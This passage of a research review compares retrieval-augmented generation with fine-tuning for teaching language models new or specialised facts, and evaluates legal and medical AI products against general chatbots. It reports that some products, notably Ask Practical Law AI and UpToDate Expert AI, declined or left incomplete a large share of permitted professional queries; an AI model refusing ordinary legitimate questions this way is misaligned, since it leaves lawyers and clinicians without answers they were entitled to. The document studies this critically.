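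In larger tests, leading models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the retrieved passages were insufficient, mostly because they had learned the answers in training. Sometimes a passage supplied one missing link or clarified an ambiguous question. A system that declined to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would lose these correct answers.

Joren and colleagues therefore used the model's stated confidence and an automatic check of whether the passages were sufficient to decide when to withhold an answer. This raised accuracy by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model, on the questions it did answer. Fine-tuning worked less well. When they trained Mistral on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers, its share of wrong answers on Musique rose to about 75%.

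### Near misses and noise

A "wrong passage" may narrowly miss the point or be useless. *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) gives a sense of the difference. In it, Yang, Mao and colleagues tested general models under four conditions, using 436 questions on combustion science, each written from a known segment of a research paper or report.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
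|---|---|
| The question alone | 23.35% |
| Passages from the field that do not contain the answer | 21.1% |
| Five passages found by searching the 2,982 source segments | 58.24% |
| The source text itself | 87.3% |

Searching more than doubled accuracy, although the program found the exact source segment for only 43.7% of the questions. Accuracy was about 70% when it found the segment and, surprisingly, about 50% when it did not. In the formula, *e*₂ was about 50% and *e*₀ about 77%, so retrieval reduced errors even when the program did not find the source segment. The segments it retrieved instead presumably contained enough related facts to answer many of the questions.

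The passages chosen because they lacked the answer instead lowered accuracy by about two points. This is weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that bad retrieval is worse than none, because the difference is small and comes without a significance test.

They also attribute the gap between 70% and 87.3% to "context contamination", meaning that the four other passages distracted the model from the right one. That is plausible, but their method of choosing questions probably widened the gap. They kept a question only if GPT-5 could answer it from the cited source sentences, which raises the 87.3%. They also discarded or rewrote questions GPT-5 could answer without help, so the 23.35% is lower than it would be on ordinary combustion questions.

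### Searching a large medical library

The strongest evidence that retrieval can do harm comes from Kim and colleagues, whose system searched about 55 million articles and passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines. They based it on designs common in earlier medical studies. Doctors and medical students checked the top 16 passages and two models' answers for 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of US medical licensing exams. They judged the passages against lists of facts that an adequate answer must contain.

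Only 21.8% of the passages supported any of the necessary facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of these facts.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, but doctors agreed only moderately on what was factual, so this one-point change means little. The share of necessary facts that Llama's answers covered also fell, by 5.3 percentage points.

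The researchers then compared how well each model covered the necessary facts with and without retrieval, depending on what had happened in the search.

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

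Retrieval made answers more complete when the model cited a supporting passage and less complete otherwise. Llama often left out facts that the search missed, even though it had included them when answering without retrieval.

The formula's simplifying assumption slightly overstates the benefit of retrieval. Without retrieval, both models already covered a larger share of the facts that the search could find than of those it missed, by about five points.

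To reduce these failures, Kim and colleagues used the model's closed-book answer as the search query, since it often mentions terms that the question lacks. They also fine-tuned a small model on the experts' judgments to filter out irrelevant passages. If the filter removed every passage, the model answered closed-book, which should bring *e*₂ closer to *e*₀.

They tested both systems on 2,374 exam questions and 1,278 published clinical cases from the JAMA journals. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

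| Model | Exams: standard / improved | Clinical cases: standard / improved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 / +6.6 | −0.3 / +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 / +2.6 | −0.7 / +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 / +0.5 | −2.2 / +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 / −1.0 | −5.0 / −1.0 |

Standard retrieval lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the table, on both tests. The 95% interval for its loss on the exams was 1.3 to 3.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With the improved system, GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss but still did no better than without retrieval. Standard retrieval made six of the nine models tested on the exams less accurate. The improved system helped seven, all but the two that were most accurate to begin with.

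The improved system also had weaknesses. In one case about a child, the model's first guess was parvovirus, so the search returned evidence about parvovirus and missed the correct diagnosis, a tick-borne disease called ehrlichiosis. In a sample of the clinical cases, experts still judged 36.3% of the cited passages irrelevant.

Search quality may explain the contrast with the oral cancer study. Finding the right page in one guideline is much easier than finding it among 55 million texts. The exams and published cases also cover established medicine that a strong model may already know. Kim and colleagues point out that their tests rarely involve the information that most motivates retrieval in medicine, such as revised guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's records. A model that has never had access to a protocol might get 90% of questions about it wrong. If it got 10% wrong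 with the right page and 92% wrong with a wrong page, retrieval would lower its error rate as long as the search found the right page more than about 2% of the time.

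## Training or retrieval for facts the model has not learned

A hospital with an unpublished protocol could train a model on it instead of having a search program look it up for each question. This avoids search errors, and the model has no extra text to process before it answers. However, models learn little from reading a fact once, and in most tests with new facts, retrieval has removed far more errors than training. Two training methods from 2026 come much closer to matching retrieval, but they require a lot of computation.

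### How often the training data stated a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a fact's frequency in the training data affects recall. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough because only a third of 300 sampled documents contained enough information to answer the question they were counted for.

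How often a fact appears in the training data probably affects a model's accuracy, apart from how hard the question is. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions dropped most where there had been many documents to remove.

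Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the BLOOM results that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Results from newer models are less discouraging, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of them. Yet these two models could not recall 25–33% of the facts unless they reasoned before answering. Obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be encoded, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled.

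When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Letting a frontier model reason for longer may therefore correct an error about an obscure public fact without any domain data. Longer reasoning cannot help with a hospital's private protocol or a rule that changed after training, unless the model can infer the answer from other facts.

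### Why one reading teaches little

A model trained on one sentence saying that the first infusion of donanemab is 350 mg may memorize only the wording. It may then fail to answer correctly when a user asks how much Kisunla (donanemab's brand name) a patient gets at the first visit, or which Alzheimer's drug starts at 350 mg.

If the training text states a drug's dose in fifty different ways, only the link between the drug and the dose stays the same, so strengthening that link lowers the loss on all fifty versions. Fifty copies of one sentence would mostly reinforce its wording. Ovadia and colleagues similarly hypothesize that a model learns a new fact only if the training text repeats it in many forms.

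### Current events in 2023

Ovadia and colleagues ran one of the first direct comparisons of training and retrieval. They tested three models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 910 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They trained each model on the articles, trained it on the articles plus ten paraphrases of each passage, or let it retrieve passages from the articles. The table shows the share of correct answers; guessing would give 25%.

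| Method | Mistral | Llama 2 | Orca 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Training on the articles | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Training with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Training with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Training on the articles alone helped two models slightly and made Llama 2 worse than guessing. Adding paraphrases helped all three, and accuracy rose each time more were added. Even with ten paraphrases, training achieved only about a sixth to a quarter of the gain from retrieval.

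Combining training with retrieval was worse than retrieval alone. In the most extreme case, Llama 2 trained on the articles without paraphrases scored 32.6% with retrieved passages, which was lower than its score without either this training or retrieval. The training had apparently damaged its ability to use a passage, or at least to choose among the answer options.

The setup favoured retrieval, since every question came from a passage in the document store. The same researchers also tested the models on five sets of exam questions, on subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, which matched the articles less closely and which the models had partly learned already. When the prompts contained no solved examples, retrieval raised accuracy by about 6 points on average and training raised it by about 2.5. The retrieval gain is based on the best results among several settings for the number of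 passages retrieved. With one passage, Mistral got 45% of the chemistry questions right, compared with 47% without retrieval. The large advantage of retrieval therefore applies to new facts and is much less certain for textbook knowledge.

### Questions that combine several facts

Retrieval might do less well when an answer depends on several facts, because the search has to find all of them. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They used Mistral, Llama 2 and a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions, each with about 7 billion parameters. One set of questions covered school science, which may have been in the models' training data. The other had more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024, which could not have been in that data. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models.

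| Method | Science | Events in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | 37.5% | 29.3% |
| Training on plain text | 38.4% | 34.7% |
| Retrieval | 66.3% | 69.3% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 82.6% | 84.3% |

Random guessing would score 12.5% on the science questions, which had eight options, and 25% on the questions about events. Training on plain text again helped little. For the events, training on the articles 20 times, apparently without paraphrases, raised accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 40 points for retrieval.

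The comparison in which fine-tuning beat retrieval was uneven, so it may not contradict the earlier results. For each short passage about an event, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write two questions and GPT-4 write two more. They fine-tuned the models on DeepSeek's questions and tested them on GPT-4's, so a fine-tuned model had usually been trained on other questions about the same passage, with their answers. It also had an added output layer that could only choose among the options, while the retrieval system used a model that had not been fine-tuned, with three solved examples in its prompt.

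Some of the gain probably came from the model learning what a correct option looks like in machine-written questions. The researchers did not measure that part by fine-tuning a model on questions about other events. They also did not give a fine-tuned model retrieved passages to test whether the gains from the two methods add up. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of fine-tuning can confuse learning facts with learning patterns in the task. Still, the result suggests that a developer who wants to train facts into a model should turn the documents into questions, not just train it on the text.

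### Errors on facts the model already had

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also increase its errors on facts it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studied this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded a company.

The researchers first tested which facts the model had already learned. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They called a fact "highly known" if all ten of the most probable answers were correct, "maybe known" if only some were, and "weakly known" if none were but a sampled answer was correct. They classed the remaining 36% of facts, for which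 all 170 answers were wrong, as "unknown".

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size drawn from each category. None of the test facts appeared in these sets, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy at the best stopping point (5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test facts: best point → 50 passes | Highly known test facts: best point → 50 passes |
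|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After 50 fine-tuning passes over facts it did not know, the model got 44% of the highly known test facts wrong. Before fine-tuning, it had answered all of these correctly, at least when the prompt contained solved examples.

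The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, it had learned most of the known examples in a mixed set and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a line to the results of all their mixed sets:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · *K* − 8.3 · *U*,

where *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% once the model has learned the known half and 36.4% once it has learned the rest as well. The effect also reached types of question that were missing from the training data, although it was less than half as large. Teaching the model where unfamiliar places are could make it more likely to name the wrong founder of a company.

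The usual explanation is that training on unknown facts also teaches the model to give specific answers that nothing in its weights supports, and it then does the same on other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites two findings consistent with this. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's replies to unfamiliar questions imitate the replies it learned for unfamiliar training examples. Later work found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

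Stopping training early avoids most of the harm, but the model has not yet learned most of the new facts by then, so this is little use to a hospital that wants to teach it a protocol. Another remedy is to replace the answers to training questions the model doesn't know with "I don't know", though the model then learns none of the new facts. When the researchers did this with a training set in which half the questions were unknown, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, and its correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

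The experiment used one model and one-line answers, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Fine-tuning had more encouraging results with "maybe known" facts. Training on them raised accuracy on similar test facts to 69.9%, about 10 points higher than training on highly known facts did. Fine-tuning seems better at making stored facts easier to recall than at adding new ones.

### Commercial fine-tuning in 2024

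Customers of OpenAI and Google could not control training in this much detail. They uploaded questions and answers, and the company returned a fine-tuned model. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how well these services taught facts to three OpenAI and two Gemini models. All five models are now old, and newer services may do better.

The OpenAI models reproduced nearly all the answers they had trained on about recent news and fictional people. When the researchers reworded the questions, the models correctly answered an average of only 73% of those about news and 48% of those about people. GPT-4o mini scored 98% on the reworded news questions and 89% on those about people, while the larger GPT-4o scored 56% and 19%. No model got better at comparing two of the fictional people, for instance by weight, even after memorizing both weights.

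Changes to existing knowledge were harder to learn. After training on revised medical guidelines, the OpenAI models correctly answered 40% of questions about example patients. GPT-4o had learned that routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, now starts at 75 for adults with no other illness. But when the researchers described a healthy 72-year-old, the model recommended the vaccine and gave the old threshold of 60. A test that only repeated the training question would have counted this fact as learned.

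The models also answered questions that had no answer. GPT-4o learned that the temperature was 103 degrees Fahrenheit at the start of a baseball game in September 2024. It gave the same figure when the researchers changed the date to 2025, which was still in the future at the time of the study.

The paper's headline averages, 37% for new knowledge and 19% for updates, include the Gemini models, which learned almost nothing and could reproduce at most 6% of the news and biographical answers they had trained on. Wu and colleagues used the default settings for everything except the number of passes through the training data, so the low scores may reflect Google's service more than the models. They did not test retrieval on the same questions.

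### Rewriting a document thousands of times

If the training text has too little variety, developers can have a language model rewrite it in different forms. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used seven prompts to rewrite passages as explanations of key concepts, outlines, implications, questions and answers, case studies, discussions and lessons from a teacher, then trained the target model on the results. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote 200 Wikipedia passages, was trained on its own versions, and was then tested on 974 questions without access to the passages.

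The model answered 31.3% of the questions correctly before training. Training on five rewritten versions of each passage, the number used in an earlier method called SEAL, raised its accuracy to 58.2%, and training on 3,200 versions raised it to 91.27%. The same model scored 91.38% without this training when it had the original passages in its prompt.

Putting the right passage in the prompt amounts to a perfect search, which is a demanding standard for a closed-book model to match. But a real search through only 200 passages would probably rarely miss the right one, and a stronger general model might make fewer errors with the same passages. The passages come from a 2016 question set based on Wikipedia, so many of them may have been in Qwen's original training data. The test shows that intensive rewriting can make facts from a small collection easy to recall, but it is weaker evidence about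 entirely new facts.

Most of the gain came from the amount of rewriting, since simple rephrasing reached 86.9% with the same number of tokens. Using varied prompts also helped. With a smaller budget of 22 million tokens, each of the seven prompts alone scored between 79.0% and 85.5%, and all seven together scored 87.7%. A combination of two of them scored 88.2%, so the exact mixture matters less.

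The method still left many errors on harder material. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.3% to 57.0% on multiple-choice questions about long texts. Two models scored 86.6% and 88.4% on questions that combine several news articles. In these tests, Tang and colleagues compared their method with other training methods, not with retrieval, and they describe it as a complement to retrieval.

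The largest training set for the 200 passages had 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times as many as the passages. If a 150-page clinical guideline has 100,000 tokens, a developer using the same ratio would have to generate and train on 400 million tokens. The developer might have to repeat much of this work whenever the guideline changed.

### Searching the weights

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RING* that finding facts in a model's weights is harder than storing them. They copy part of each layer, train the copies on the new documents, and leave the original weights to handle other knowledge. They then train the model to write out the relevant passage from memory before answering. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward the model for reproducing the right passage and answering correctly.

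The researchers tested it on about 170,000 Chinese news articles and their English translations. The articles were from June and July 2025, after the training data of the Qwen3 models they used ended. The table shows the share of correct answers. "Ordinary training" means training all the weights on the articles and then on questions about them. The version with reranking kept the three highest-ranked of ten retrieved documents.

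| Method | 8B, English | 8B, Chinese | 14B, English | 14B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | 6.8% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Ordinary training | 26.9% | 27.1% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Retrieval, one document | 33.8% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| Retrieval with reranking | 39.5% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| RING | 35.1% | 32.4% | 41.2% | 37.9% |

RING clearly beat ordinary training. It scored 4 to 9 points below the best retrieval system with the smaller model. With the larger model, it scored 3 points above that system in English and 2 points below it in Chinese. The paper's claim that RING matches or surpasses retrieval is too strong for the smaller model.

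The comparison also favoured RING, whose training included 317,000 instruction examples and another 200,000 for reinforcement learning, while the retrieval systems used the original Qwen models with no training on the task. Fine-tuning those models to use retrieved passages might have widened retrieval's lead or restored it. The larger Qwen model did slightly worse than the smaller one with the same search program, which is odd and suggests that the retrieval systems could have been improved. Every system in the table got more than half the questions wrong.

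The results do support the argument about finding facts. Without reinforcement learning, the 8B version of RING scored 28.4% in English. Rewarding only the form and correctness of its answers raised the score to 32.2%, and adding a reward for reproducing the right passage raised it to 35.1%. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often store facts they cannot recall.

RING's main practical advantage is speed. The 8B version began its reply after 0.4 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for the best retrieval system. But RING needs more training to cover new documents, and the passage it writes before answering may be distorted because it comes from the model's weights. Xu and colleagues recommend checking its output against external documents when users need exact citations.

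## Specialised legal and medical products against general chatbots

Lawyers and doctors mostly use domain grounding through finished products, and vendors publish little about how these work. Lexis+ AI, for example, is a legal research product from LexisNexis. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) could establish little more than that it searches the company's legal documents with a proprietary retrieval system and puts every prompt through at least five "checkpoints". OpenEvidence, a medical product that is free to US clinicians, has no public version numbers. Outsiders can't test such products with retrieval switched off, so they can't run a matched comparison.

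A specialised product can be compared as a whole with a general chatbot, but domain grounding is only one of several differences between them. In law, three products from 2024 gave fewer false answers than GPT-4, partly because they left more questions unanswered. In medicine, two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence.

### Three legal products and GPT-4 in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by the company's lawyers. GPT-4 answered the same questions without access to outside documents.

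The 202 queries included practice questions for the bar exam, questions on which federal appeals courts disagree, and questions with a false premise, such as a request for the notable opinions of a judge who never existed. The researchers registered the queries publicly before the tests, so they could not choose questions that a product had already got wrong.

They graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the system declined to answer, missed the point of the question, or made correct claims without citing a source. This standard is stricter than groundedness in the usual technical sense, because it counts a faithful summary of an overruled case as a hallucination, and would do the same for an answer that accurately cited the old donanemab label. Another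 grader, who had only the written rules, relabelled 48 answers and agreed with the first label on 85.4% of them.

The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers and gives the share of the rest that contained a hallucination.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, complete answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
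| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three products hallucinated on fewer queries than GPT-4. Nearly all of Ask Practical Law AI's advantage came from not answering, since its complete answers were about as likely to contain a hallucination as GPT-4's. GPT-4 also answered more queries accurately than either Thomson Reuters product. Only Lexis+ AI both hallucinated less than GPT-4 and answered more queries accurately.

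How the other systems rank depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose again that one hallucinated answer cancels out *L* accurate ones and an incomplete answer counts as zero. GPT-4 then scores higher than Westlaw's product if *L* is below about 0.6, and higher than Ask Practical Law AI if *L* is below about 1.1. For a lawyer who might face sanctions over a false citation, *L* is surely higher than that. At an *L* of 2, Lexis+ AI scores 63 and the others all score below zero, so a lawyer who could not check the answers would do better not to use those other systems.

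Westlaw's product appears to run on GPT-4, so the product and GPT-4 itself are the closest the study comes to a matched pair. The product gave fewer hallucinated answers than GPT-4 (66 against 87), but also fewer accurate ones (85 against 98). The two may have used different versions of GPT-4, and they had different instructions. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led it to answer more questions, both correctly and incorrectly. A prompt that encouraged caution might have narrowed the gap in hallucinations.

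### Where searching the law helped

The counts for each type of query show a clearer pattern than the totals. Fifty queries concerned well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use, or questions that the US Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019. Another 40 concerned disagreements between appeals courts, recent changes in the law, or the local rules of particular federal courts. The table shows how many answers contained a hallucination.

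| Queries | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established rules and Supreme Court rulings (50) | 8 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| Court disagreements, recent changes and local rules (40) | 27 | 6 | 15 | 13 |

On established law, GPT-4 did about as well as Lexis+ AI and much better than Westlaw's product. On the other group of questions, GPT-4 hallucinated in two thirds of its answers, more than four times as often as Lexis+ AI. This fits the argument that domain data help most when the general model lacks the information. Supreme Court rulings are widely discussed online, while few web pages explain how many days' notice the Southern District of Indiana requires before a subpoena.

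The groups are small, and Magesh and colleagues did not test the difference between them. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete responses to 19 of the first 50 queries and 24 of the other 40, so its counts are again low in large part because answers are missing.

### Errors that retrieval left in place

The products list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could look for the likely cause or causes of each hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name.

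Westlaw's search often found relevant cases, but the model then misread them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. In one answer, it cited a Supreme Court decision for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, when the Court had held the opposite. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and their length probably added to its hallucinations.

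Both companies' products sometimes relied on outdated law. Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching cars as valid and supported this by citing the decision that had overruled it. In several answers, Westlaw's product stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product writes its statements first, then adds citations and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a lawyer who checked every citation would miss some of the statements most likely to be false.

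### What the vendors had promised

Before the study, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's product "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The LexisNexis claim is defensible only if any citation that links to a real document counts as hallucination-free. For example, when asked about the judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

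After the tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its product and said that the company promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's product three times and granted it after they published their first results, so they tested it in late May 2024, a month after the others.

These rates apply only to the versions tested. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing even during the study, and both the products and the general models have changed far more since, so the study is weak evidence about how legal products compare with the general chatbots of late 2026. It does refute the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations. But the researchers chose difficult queries to test that claim, so the rates of one answer in three or one in six do not estimate how often a lawyer would have encountered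 a hallucination in ordinary work.

### Frontier models ahead on a hospital's queries

Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) tested two medical products, OpenEvidence and the subscription-based UpToDate Expert AI, against three frontier models with search switched on: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Nature Medicine* published the comparison in June 2026 as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*.

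The first two tests used 500 public questions each. The first set came from MedQA, which follows the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the second came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with criteria for grading the replies. The frontier models did better on both, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on HealthBench.

The third test, which is the most informative, used 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone Health had put to the hospital's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer. The researchers also included Google Search's AI Overviews as an example of what any doctor can get for free.

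Some raters added notes to their low scores, and the researchers later sorted 101 of these notes by type of problem. The table gives each system's average rating and, for three of these problems, the number of notes that mentioned each one.

| System | Average rating | Factual errors | Safety-critical omissions | Disorganised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
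| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

All twelve clinicians rated the frontier models above the medical products overall, and every statistically significant difference was between the top three systems and the bottom three. The clinicians agreed poorly on individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), though those who disagreed were usually one point apart. The order of the two groups is therefore much more reliable than the rating of any single answer.

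Raters also marked whether each answer contained harmful content or a hallucination, and the systems did not differ significantly on either (*p* = 0.55 and *p* = 0.42). With only 100 answers from each system, the test could easily have missed a small difference, such as 1% against 4%. But it does rule out a large reduction in hallucinations as the explanation for the frontier models' higher ratings.

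Vishwanath and colleagues conclude from OpenEvidence's low clarity score, 2.84, that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The notes only partly support this. They record disorganised answers far more often for OpenEvidence than for any other system, but they also record 12 cases where it omitted safety-critical information, compared with two to four for each frontier model. Such an omission leaves a doctor without the warning even if the system could have supplied it. These counts are only a rough guide, because writing notes was optional and the researchers devised the categories after reading them.

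UpToDate's low rating may instead reflect how often it declined to answer. It declined 19% of the queries, while the frontier models and OpenEvidence declined 1% to 3%. If raters gave every refusal the lowest possible score, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.7, as high as the frontier models'. If they gave some refusals credit for safety, that average was lower.

### How peer review changed the study

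The original study did not include the hospital queries. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that the first version relied on the two public tests and used one OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, to grade HealthBench. One referee objected that OpenAI had thus supplied the test, the grader and one of the best-scoring systems. The referee also pointed out that frontier models might have seen the public questions during training, and that no physicians had been asked to rate the answers.

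The researchers added the hospital queries in response. These queries had never been published, so models are very unlikely to have trained on them, and the results matched the public tests. For HealthBench, the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This reduced the influence of any one company, but all three graders were also among the models being tested. The referee still saw some circularity, and the researchers agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence.

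The researchers could not resolve an objection that they had accessed the systems differently. They queried the frontier models through programming interfaces (APIs) with fixed settings, but had to use the medical products through a web browser because neither had a public API. Hidden instructions or length limits in the browser version may have affected the answers. The referee suggested matching answer length or format across systems. The researchers declined because doctors see the product's own format and a badly organised answer is a real disadvantage. Their decision is reasonable if the aim is to help buyers choose between products, but it makes the comparison less informative about medical knowledge.

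The timing also favoured the frontier models on the public tests, because the researchers compared frontier models from February 2026 with answers they had collected from the medical products between September and November 2025. They queried the products again only for the hospital test.

### The companies' objections

Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reported in July that OpenEvidence had demanded a retraction of the paper and a public apology. The company alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". It said the researchers had asked for an API to power the hospital's own medical AI, which would have competed with its product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules.

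OpenEvidence's main scientific objection was contamination, which Kucharski also describes in *Benchmark bickering*. The objection is strong for the MedQA and HealthBench results but does not apply to the hospital queries. OpenEvidence has itself continued to use MedQA. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's new model, Darwin, became the first to score 100% on the test in September 2026. MedQA can no longer be used to rank systems that score this high, whatever they trained on.

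UpToDate objected that the study used a small sample that others could not reproduce and lacked a rigorous clinical standard for judging the answers. The researchers had released their grading criteria and some sample queries, but not the full set of queries. Keeping the queries private stops future models from training on them, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the ratings.

Two outside experts told Spichak that the hospital queries were the most convincing part of the study. One of them, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, added that an overall rating would favour frontier models because they are more fluent and conversational. A clinician may rate a clearly written answer above a clumsier one with the same facts.

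### The opposite result on OpenEvidence's queries

Later in June 2026, a second team compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, again with search switched on (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*). The team used 620 queries that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June. For the evaluation, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons, each between two unlabelled answers to a question from the physician's own specialty.

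For each pair, the physician chose which answer was more accurate, or marked them as about equal, and did the same for four other qualities. The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / all comparisons.

If physicians preferred a system in 50 of 100 comparisons and rejected it in 20, its win difference would be 30 points. The table gives results from the main analysis, which covered physicians who saw the answers without their citations.

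| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 18.4 to 30.8 points (95% interval), a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenEvidence also came first for completeness, source quality and ease of verification, and general models that judged the same pairs mostly agreed that it was best.

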